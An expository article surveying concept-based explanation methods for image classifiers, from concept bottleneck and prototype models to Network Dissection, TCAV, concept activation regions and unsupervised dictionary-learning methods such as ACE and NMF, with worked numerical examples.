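# Ante-hoc and post-hoc concept explanations, with and without concept labels

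## Two questions that sort concept methods

A concept explanation describes what a neural network does in terms people recognise, such as "striped" or "hooked beak", instead of in pixels or raw numbers. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce one, mostly for image classifiers, and two questions sort nearly all of them. The first is whether the designers trained the network to reason through concepts or someone looked for concepts in it afterwards. The second is whether anyone had to label examples of each concept. The answers determine what a user must supply and affect how much users should trust the explanation.

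### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's output is close to the desired one. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, note that these adjustments lead the units in those layers to represent important features of the task.

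When the network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activations. If the layer has 500 neurons, the list gives the photograph's coordinates in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of changes to the activations, such as raising one neuron's a lot, lowering another's slightly, and leaving a third's alone. If photographs of striped things mostly lie further along some direction than other photographs do, that direction can stand for "striped".

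*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as translation between two spaces. *E*ₘ contains the network's inputs and activations, and *E*ₕ contains the concepts people use. An interpretation is a function *g*: *E*ₘ → *E*ₕ, which doesn't have to be perfect. It may miss part of the network's state, and it will never cover every human concept.

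*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists single neurons and clusters of points, as well as directions, as ways to tie a concept to activations. Single neurons are the easiest to interpret, but networks tend to spread information over many of them, so directions became the standard choice.

### From heatmaps to concepts

The older kind of explanation for an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map. A common method calculates how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly (the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel) and colours the most influential pixels brightest. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one for the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially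 the same. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not what information the network used from them.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from heatmaps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly whether each one depended on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from two of these networks and rated how important the image and the caption were. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test was small, covered only two kinds of heatmap, and was run by people proposing a rival method, so it doesn't show that heatmaps fail in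 general.

Better heatmaps wouldn't solve a more basic problem. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that pixels and other raw features may mean little to a non-expert even when the method ranks them correctly. Heatmaps also don't let a user test a chosen concept, such as stripes, and the user has to inspect one picture at a time to draw any conclusion about a whole class.

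### Before or after training

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "post-hoc" for explanations extracted from a finished model and contrasted it with "transparency", not "ante-hoc". Eighteen months later, Holzinger and colleagues presented both "post-hoc" and "ante-hoc" as terms from law, meaning "after this" and "before this". Their definition of ante-hoc already included both something that occurs before the event in question and explainability that the designer builds into the model's structure.

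Some work still uses "ante-hoc" in its literal sense of "before the event". *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as ante-hoc if it comes before the thing it explains, *t*_E < *t*_X. By this definition, a car that announces why it is about to brake would be giving an ante-hoc explanation, whatever software runs it. Most machine-learning research uses the design sense instead, but not consistently. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, find that the literature uses "post-hoc" fairly consistently but applies "ante-hoc" to transparent models, models that obey the constraints of a domain, and models that merely output an explanation along with the prediction.

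The terms ante-hoc and post-hoc can be defined more strictly for concept methods. A model is ante-hoc if training gives it a layer of concepts and it computes its prediction from that layer. A method is post-hoc if it examines an already trained network and leaves it unchanged. The stricter definition excludes some work called ante-hoc. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) train a concept module alongside an ordinary classifier, with a penalty when a prediction made from the concepts disagrees with the classifier's own. The reported prediction comes from the ordinary classifier, so editing a concept doesn't change it.

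The line was easy to draw with older models, since a person can follow the branches of a small decision tree but can't follow a deep network. An ante-hoc concept model is still a deep network up to its concept layer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a bird classifier in which a large image network turns pixels into scores for 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and one linear layer uses those scores to choose among 200 species. A person can read the linear layer, which has one weight for each pair of attribute and species, 22,400 in all. But how the image network gets "hooked beak" from the pixels is as obscure as in any other deep network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, calls this "selective interpretability".

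Sokol and Vogt argue that even a transparent model can need post-hoc processing, which blurs the line between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations. A huge decision tree is transparent in principle but too large for anyone to take in, so an algorithm has to extract a few short rules from it after training. Those rules are still true of the tree. Sokol and Vogt would rather ask whether an explanation gets its information from the model's own parts or from a separate stand-in.

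### One bird classifier, four ways

Lee and colleagues call a method supervised if it starts from concepts that someone has specified, typically with labelled examples, and unsupervised if it tries to identify which concepts a network has learned. Labels for the task itself, here the species, don't make a method supervised in this sense. Papers differ on how to classify individual methods. Sarkar and colleagues classify Kim and colleagues' method as unsupervised, apparently because the training data need no concept annotation, while Poeta and colleagues call it supervised because the user has to collect examples of each concept. The second classification is more useful because collecting those examples is the main work.

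Crossing the two distinctions gives a grid.

| | Concept labels | No concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc** | Test a trained classifier for chosen concepts | Group a trained classifier's activations |
| **Ante-hoc** | Concept bottleneck model | Prototype network |

Suppose the owner of a bird classifier already in use wants to know whether stripes affect its predictions. The owner supplies the network, access to its activations, some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The striped things needn't be birds, and Kim and colleagues found 30 pictures per concept enough in some cases. A small linear classifier, or probe, finds the direction in the activations that separates the two sets, called a concept activation vector. For each concept and species, the method then calculates the share of that species' photographs whose score for the species would rise with a small step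 in the concept's direction.

If the owner has no particular concept in mind, the method needs only the network and a set of photographs. An algorithm clusters the activations, or breaks them down into a few recurring directions, and returns groups of similar images or image patches. One group might show green plumage, or it might show the leaves behind the bird. The groups have no names, and Lee and colleagues stress that a person still has to look at each one and decide what it shows, if it shows anything a person would recognise.

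Both ante-hoc cells require a training run. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts first and then predicts the answer from them. Koh and colleagues trained one on bird photographs, each labelled with its species and 112 attributes. The model outputs a species and the attribute scores used to predict it. A user who spots a wrong score can correct it and recompute the species, which is called an intervention. The labels are the expensive part, and they are rougher than they look. The public collection has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and set each by majority vote within a species, so if more than half the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow gets that label. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) objects that this introduces artefacts, because every photograph of a species gets identical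 labels. That presumably includes photographs in which the wings aren't visible.

A prototype network can be trained on photographs labelled only with species. In the version that Rudin describes, a special layer picks out parts of these photographs during training, such as a typical blue jay's head, to serve as prototypes. The network then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble the prototypes and chooses the species by a weighted sum of the similarities. The user sees the predicted species, such as "clay-coloured sparrow", together with the matching patches of head, throat and feathers, but has to work out whether a throat patch matched on colour, shape or lighting.

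### Choosing a method

Poeta and colleagues turn the grid into a short questionnaire for users. The opening question is whether the user can modify the model. Someone who can't, or doesn't want to, goes to post-hoc methods. Next comes whether the user has annotated concepts. A follow-up question then splits most of the cells:

- With labels and a fixed network, does the user want to relate concepts to output classes, or to find which neurons respond to a concept?
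- With labels and a new network, do the labels belong to the task's own dataset or to a separate one?
- With a new network and no labels, should the concepts be clusters or prototypes?

The questionnaire gives users who can build a new model two extra options that it doesn't list for post-hoc methods. They can combine a few labelled concepts with unlabelled ones, or have another model create the concepts. Since the survey covers work from 2017 to July 2023, this difference may reflect what people had built by then more than what is possible.

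### Semantics and grounding

The word "unsupervised" fits poorly when a model creates the concepts, because no person labels anything but the concepts still have names. Knab and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 papers on bottleneck models, address this by splitting the labelling question into concept semantics, which covers which concepts the model uses and what they mean, and concept grounding, which links each concept to patterns in the data. In their notation, an encoder turns the input *x* into an embedding *z* = *g*(*x*), a second function computes the concept scores *c* = *h*_S(*z*), and a predictor gives the answer *y* = *f*(*c*). Semantics specifies *S*, the list of concepts and their meanings, and grounding specifies *h*.

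Naming concepts and learning to detect them can happen in either order. In a top-down method, an expert or a language model lists the concepts, and training then produces a detector for each one. Koh and colleagues worked this way. In a bottom-up method, an algorithm finds recurring patterns, and a person or a model names them later. This order suits problems where nobody knows beforehand which concepts matter.

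Knab and colleagues record a source for each step in every model they review, and their entries show that "unsupervised" can mean little unless the step is specified. In a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues, an algorithm found the patterns without labels (unsupervised grounding), but people supplied their meanings (the semantics). A 2024 model by Rao and colleagues also has unsupervised grounding, but its names come from a vision-language model, a network trained on images with text. In a 2025 model by De Santis and colleagues, neither step used human labels or a language model. Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) took the list of concepts from a language model and used a vision-language model to detect them, so their method is top-down and uses no human labelling, but it doesn't discover concepts.

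### Whether to build concepts in

Rudin thinks that where the stakes are high, people should almost always build interpretable models (ante-hoc) instead of explaining black boxes (post-hoc). An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, and then nobody would need the original. So every explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but rely on different factors. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never takes race as input.

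This argument applies most strongly to stand-in models and less to concept probes, which read the network's own activations. It also equates "incomplete" with "false". Sokol and Vogt give the example of a counterfactual, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified". An algorithm can find it after training, and it is true of the model, though it covers only one applicant. A post-hoc explanation, though necessarily partial, can therefore be correct. Part of Rudin's worry remains. Poeta and colleagues, who recommend post-hoc methods for many uses, grant that these methods can't guarantee that the network uses the concepts in question. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists a more practical objection from critics, that in some tests people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without them.

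The case for post-hoc methods is strong and mostly practical. Lipton observes that they can be applied to opaque models after the fact without reducing their predictive performance. Kim and colleagues add that starting over with an interpretable model takes a lot of resources for anyone who already has a good model, and that their method accepts concepts nobody thought of during training. Ante-hoc methods are not an option for a network that is already in use and can't be retrained.

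Rudin replies that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. The best evidence comes from tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts that uses more than 130 factors. Results on images are mixed. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, but on knee x-rays their bottlenecks did at least as well as the standard network. These results are compatible with Rudin's view, since she denies only that a trade-off is *necessary*. Knab and colleagues suggest that a trade-off is likely when the concept list omits information the task needs, because the bottleneck loses that information.

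In the same bird experiment, linear probes on the standard network got 9.3% of attribute labels wrong, about three times the error of the bottleneck models, which had been trained on those attributes. This is a warning for post-hoc work, because the standard network classified species well but evidently had not encoded all the birdwatchers' attributes in a form that a linear probe could recover.

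## Testing a trained network for labelled concepts

Post-hoc supervised methods either find which neurons respond to a concept or relate concepts to output classes. The neuron methods are simpler.

### Matching units to concepts

An image network usually applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so the activations of one filter, or unit, form a grid called an activation map, with high values where the unit responds strongly. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each map as a rough outline of what the unit detects and compared it with labelled regions of the same pictures.

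The labels came from Broden, a collection that the team put together from existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, though texture and scene labels apply to a whole picture. The procedure for each unit is:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation map.
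2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and keep the positions above the threshold. These form the unit's mask, *M*.
4. For each concept, compare the masks with the labelled regions, *L*, by dividing the area they share by the area that either covers, summed over the pictures: IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|. This is called intersection over union.
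5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 2,000 pixels, so the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed how many units got a label but not how the networks ranked.

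They also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw the image patches that most activated each unit in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. In the last layer of filters, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the units that people could interpret, compared with 91% for labels written by a person. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few concepts that suit the simple patterns those units detect. A unit that detects something missing from Broden scores badly even if people can easily tell what it detects.

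Single units line up with nameable concepts much more often than random directions in activation space do. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last filter layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The replacement rotated the activation space without losing information, so a network adjusted for it would classify exactly as before. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer different concepts than the original units did.

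That still doesn't make one unit enough for one concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, point out that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts to represent, so at least some concepts must be spread over several units. They gave each unit *k* a weight *w*ₖ and trained the weights so that the units together outlined the concept:

*M* = σ(Σₖ *w*ₖ · [*A*ₖ > *T*ₖ])

The bracket equals 1 where the unit's activation *A*ₖ exceeds its threshold *T*ₖ and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Giving one unit a weight of 1 and all the others 0 is equivalent to using that unit alone, as Network Dissection does.

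For 92% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 76% in its last, the mixture outlined the concept in held-out pictures at least as well as the best single unit did. The exceptions were mostly concepts that cover a tiny part of the picture or have few examples. At detecting only whether a picture contained the concept, the mixture did worse than the best single unit for 133 concepts in the last layer, and 103 of these had at most 20 training pictures that contained the concept.

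Fong and Vedaldi also found that one unit can respond to several concepts. A unit in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so none of those labels fits it alone. Another option is to give a single unit a more complicated label. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a method that labels units with logical combinations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

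The weights for a concept form a vector, so concepts can be compared by the angle between their vectors. The concepts nearest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse". *CE-FAM* (2025) also represents a concept as a weighted fusion of activation maps, but learns it with the help of a vision-language model.

### TCAV

A network can encode stripes without using them to recognise zebras. Kim and colleagues designed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to measure how a concept affects a network's prediction of a class. The earlier example of stripes and bird species used this method. The user chooses a layer *l*, a concept *C* and a class *k*.

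The network processes each concept picture and random picture *x* up to layer *l*, producing activations *f*ₗ(*x*), and the linear probe learns to separate the two groups. With two activations, the probe's boundary is a straight line. With more, it is a flat surface called a hyperplane. The concept activation vector (CAV) *v* has length 1, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept's side. Moving the activations along *v* raises the probe's score for "striped" more than moving them the same distance in any other direction.

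The next step uses photographs of the class. For each one, the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, ∇*h*ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)). The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each activation rises. Its dot product with the CAV is the photograph's sensitivity to the concept:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*

*S*(*x*) is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

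Take a layer with only two activations. Two striped pictures produce (7, 3) and (4, 7), and two random pictures produce (3, 0) and (0, 4). The widest gap between the two pairs has the line 4*a*₁ + 3*a*₂ = 24.5 down its middle. The perpendicular to that line is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs might then give these results:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
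|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 |
| D | (3, −2) | 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Photograph C would have lowered it just as much with a sensitivity of −20, and a concept that raises every zebra score by a trivial amount gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes the size into account. The gradients differ between photographs because the network's later layers are nonlinear. If the zebra score were a fixed weighted sum of the two activations, every photograph would have the same gradient and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

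Any two sets of pictures will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they run a two-sided t-test on the resulting TCAV scores and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras. With 500 runs, even an average barely above 0.5 can pass, so a significant result means that the effect is consistent but not necessarily large.

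Researchers can also train a CAV against pictures of rival concepts instead of random pictures. A CAV trained on striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones represents what is specific to stripes, whereas one trained against random pictures may partly represent texture in general.

Kim and colleagues found several associations between classes and concepts that were not class labels. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "female" for aprons, and pictures of arms for dumbbells. They also tested TCAV on their networks trained on captioned pictures, where accuracy on uncaptioned pictures shows roughly what each network relied on. For cabs, the TCAV score for the image was high in every network, and all of them could recognise cabs without captions. For cucumbers, both the score and the accuracy on uncaptioned pictures rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV can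 track what a network relies on, though it comes from four networks and a very obvious pair of concepts.

In a medical test, the network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook level 1 for level 2. TCAV gave a fairly high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level, which is consistent with the mistake. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

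A user can check a CAV by sorting pictures by how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. Sorting can reveal that the CAV's example pictures contained something besides the intended concept.

Lee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that essentially all post-hoc supervised methods were still based on the linear models of Net2Vec and TCAV. Researchers have also used concept activation vectors (CAVs) to convert trained networks into concept models.

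### When no straight boundary fits

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that there is no reason to expect this, since the network was trained to separate classes, without concept labels.

In their example, the activations of tigers lie around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so a linear output layer can classify them all. But no straight line puts tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other, so there is no direction for "striped" even though the network can distinguish striped animals from plain ones.

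A concept activation region (CAR) replaces the direction with an area of the activation space that may consist of separate patches. The region consists roughly of the points that are closer, on average, to the positive examples than to the negative ones, with closeness measured by a kernel, a function that falls with distance. In practice, a support vector classifier, which needs to store only some of the examples, draws the boundary. The TCAR score is the share of a class's photographs whose activations fall inside the region, so in the example it is 1 for tigers and 0 for cows.

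Unlike TCAV's score, this one doesn't use the gradient of the class score, so it measures whether photographs of a class have the concept, as far as the activations reveal, and not whether the concept raises the prediction. This difference matters for the main comparison between them, in which Crabbé and van der Schaar correlated each score with the true share of a class's examples that show the concept. The correlation on bird photographs was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV, and on handwritten digits it was 1.00 and 0.60. They criticize TCAV for linking American crows with yellow wings, which crows don't have. But TCAV is meant to measure a concept's effect on the prediction, not how often the concept appears. A network could in principle give a higher crow score to a bird with slightly yellower wings, though that would be odd, and TCAV would then be right to link the two.

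In the fairer comparison, between the two probes, the flexible boundary was clearly better at recognising concepts in new examples, especially in the later layers. It is less clear how often this matters. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of probe on newer image and text networks and got very similar accuracies. In the later layers, the two gave the same answer for more than 80% of examples. Using regions also means losing the single direction, so there is no longer a step that can simply be read as "more striped".

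Crabbé and van der Schaar also applied regions to a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. Probes recovered the five grades doctors use with 90% to 100% accuracy. The grades weren't among the inputs, but the two scores that determine them were, which weakens their claim that the network rediscovered medical knowledge.

### How many examples, and from where

Network Dissection needs the most laborious labels, because someone has to mark the pixels that show each concept. TCAV and concept regions need only a set of images with the concept and a set without it.

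Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept for the dumbbell test, which is close to the minimum. Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. Tětková and colleagues compared 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples. With 30 or 50, accuracy was relatively low and, for some concepts, fluctuated from layer to layer. It stabilised above 200 and was highest at 1,000.

The pictures needn't come from the task's own data, so Kim and colleagues could take pictures for their dumbbell concepts from an image search engine. Tětková and colleagues automated the collection. The user picks an exact meaning, such as "house" the building rather than the television series, from a knowledge graph (a database of linked concepts), and the program downloads matching pictures from Wikimedia Commons. For four of five concepts, probes trained on these pictures were more accurate than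 probes trained on Pascal, a standard labelled dataset, when each probe was tested on pictures from its own source.

### The choice of pictures changes the explanation

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how this freedom affects explanations. They used three methods to explain one network, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, and ran each method once with labelled pictures from ADE20k and once with labelled pictures from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, so either would have been a normal choice.

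The simplest method fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to the network's predictions. The concepts with the largest weights depended on which dataset supplied the labels. For "hockey arena", they were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the top concepts with Pascal included dog.

Network Dissection labelled 123 neurons with both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of them got very different labels (69 by the count in the appendix). One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Neurons that respond to both concepts explain few of these disagreements. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 passed the usual cut-off for both labels.

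The TCAV experiment compared two CAVs for each of 32 concepts by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1. "Ceiling" had the highest value, 0.27, while "bag" had 0.006 and "rock" −0.02. The layer has 512 neurons, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so many of these pairs were hardly more alike than chance. The probes still performed well on their own dataset, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time.

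Two accurate probes for the same concept can point in different directions if several features of the pictures correlate with the concept, because a probe can use any feature that separates its two sets of pictures. Pictures of bedrooms in Pascal, for example, tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The difference in direction may not matter much to a user who only wants to detect bags, but TCAV multiplies the direction by the gradient, so a different direction can produce a different explanation.

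Tětková and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. The cosine similarity between their CAVs from Wikimedia and those from Pascal was between 0.15 and 0.5. When only the random pictures changed, it was about 0.6 to 0.86, so the source of the pictures mattered much more than which random pictures were used. TCAV's significance test varies only the random pictures, so it can't detect the effect of the source.

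### Hard concepts and long lists

An explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They trained linear probes for the concepts, then scored both the probes and the network's class predictions by average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In the bird data, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. They also examined the explanations of ten scenes, and in each case at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene. For "bathroom", all five were harder, including "toilet" and "bathtub".

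The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear probe on features learned for another purpose. The result shows that the toilet concept was hard to read from features of this kind, not that a toilet is inherently harder to recognise than a bathroom. That difficulty is enough to cast doubt on an explanation that uses the concept.

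People's ability to use concept explanations is also limited. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers and gave some of them concept explanations. These workers ticked the concepts they saw in each photograph, the explanations turned the ticks into scores for four scenes, and the workers guessed which scene the network had chosen. Another group saw only example photographs for each scene.

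| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Longer lists took more time and made people miss more concepts, without improving their guesses. People guessed only slightly better with concept explanations than with example photographs, even though the test used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would have led to the right answer. After seeing how accurate lists of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts were, 82% of workers preferred 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% wanted 64. The paper's recommended limit of 32 comes mostly from these preferences, since recognition was already falling between 8 and 16. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer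 looking for a fault might accept a longer list, but Network Dissection draws on more than a thousand concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose three remedies: use labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain, and show fewer than 32 concepts. They admit that only the limit on the number of concepts is easy to follow, because very few large datasets have concept labels, and they call for more varied datasets that do. Downloading pictures by concept, as Tětková and colleagues do, makes labels easier to get but doesn't make the pictures resemble the training data. The advice on resemblance also weakens part of TCAV's appeal, which was that users could define a concept with pictures from anywhere. They still can, but they should repeat the test with pictures from a second source before believing the result.

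## Finding concepts in a trained network without labels

People who test a network for labelled concepts can find only the ones they thought to look for. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to TCAV in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, arguing that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may pick the wrong ones. Post-hoc unsupervised methods start from the network's activations instead.

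### One operation, several constraints

The methods look quite different in their original papers, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they are all versions of one operation, called dictionary learning. The user runs a set of pictures through the network and stacks the activations in a matrix *A*, with one row per picture and one column per neuron. The algorithm then looks for two matrices whose product comes close to *A*:

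*A* ≈ *UD*

Each row of *D*, the dictionary, is a direction in activation space. Each row of *U* contains one picture's coefficients, which are the amounts of each direction that add up to that picture's activations. The algorithm chooses both matrices to minimize the sum of the squared errors, ‖*A* − *UD*‖². With 1,000 pictures, 500 neurons and 20 directions, *U* and *D* together contain 30,000 numbers, while *A* contains 500,000, so the directions must capture patterns that many pictures share.

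Suppose a layer has three neurons and the pictures are four crops from bird photographs.

| Crop | What it shows | Activations | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Striped wing | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | Leaves | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | Striped wing, a few leaves | (4, 3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | Leaves, part of a striped wing | (2, 3, 6) | (1, 2) |

The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) reproduce all four rows exactly. For example, crop 3 is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). The algorithm receives only the activations, but a person looking at the crops can see that (2, 1, 0) goes with stripes and (0, 1, 3) with leaves.

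Other methods factor this matrix differently. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that most unsupervised methods differ only in the constraints they place on *U* and *D*, and these constraints determine which directions they find.

| Method | Requirement | Directions for the four crops |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-means clustering | Each picture uses one direction, with a coefficient of 1 | (1, 1, 1.5) and (3, 3, 4.5) |
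| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are perpendicular | (0.44, 0.47, 0.76) and (0.79, 0.20, −0.58) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | *U* and *D* contain no negative numbers | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) |

Clustering replaces each crop with the average of its group. The best two groups here are crops 1 and 2 and crops 3 and 4, and one average is exactly three times the other. So the clusters separate faint patterns from strong ones and lose the difference between stripes and leaves. Using only four crops exaggerates the problem, but Fel and colleagues note that clustering in general can't represent a mixture, because it assigns each picture a single concept. PCA's directions reproduce the crops perfectly, but one is a blend of everything and the other is roughly stripes minus leaves. Of the three methods, only NMF returns directions that a person could easily name.

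### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani and colleagues avoid the mixture problem by cutting the pictures up first. Their method, automated concept-based explanation (ACE), takes a trained classifier and photographs of one class; 50 were enough in their experiments. It divides each photograph into 15 segments, then again into 50 and into 80, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. Fifty photographs therefore give 7,250 segments. ACE resizes each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and records the activations it produces in a late layer. It then clusters the segments with *k*-means and discards any that are far from their cluster's centre. Each remaining cluster serves as a set of concept pictures, and ACE calculates a TCAV score for it.

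The team applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of the word "Police" for recognising police vans. For basketball, though, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. ACE's main advantage over a labelled test is that nobody needed to suspect jerseys beforehand.

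Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six images, five of which showed the same concept. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. This is good evidence that ACE's clusters are coherent, although ACE had already discarded the segments that fitted worst. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass in a single police van photograph, which ACE should discard because it is unrelated to the class. But ACE would probably also discard a shortcut that the network uses only on rare photographs.

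The team also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, so patches of zebra skin could be enough for it to predict "zebra", even without the whole animal. But stretched segments and collages are unlike the training images, and Fel and colleagues warn that using segments may bias the explanations.

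### Directions that only add up

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced ACE's clustering with matrix factorisation. Their framework, ICE, is "invertible" because a user can turn the coefficients back into approximate activations, run these through the rest of the network, and measure how much information the explanation loses. Of the factorisations they compared, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) did best on both fidelity and interpretability, including in experiments with people.

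Many networks set negative activations to zero, so non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) suits their layers. NMF allows no negative numbers in its coefficients or directions, so one direction can't cancel part of another. The directions therefore tend to represent parts, such as a head or a patch of fur, instead of the contrasts that PCA produces.

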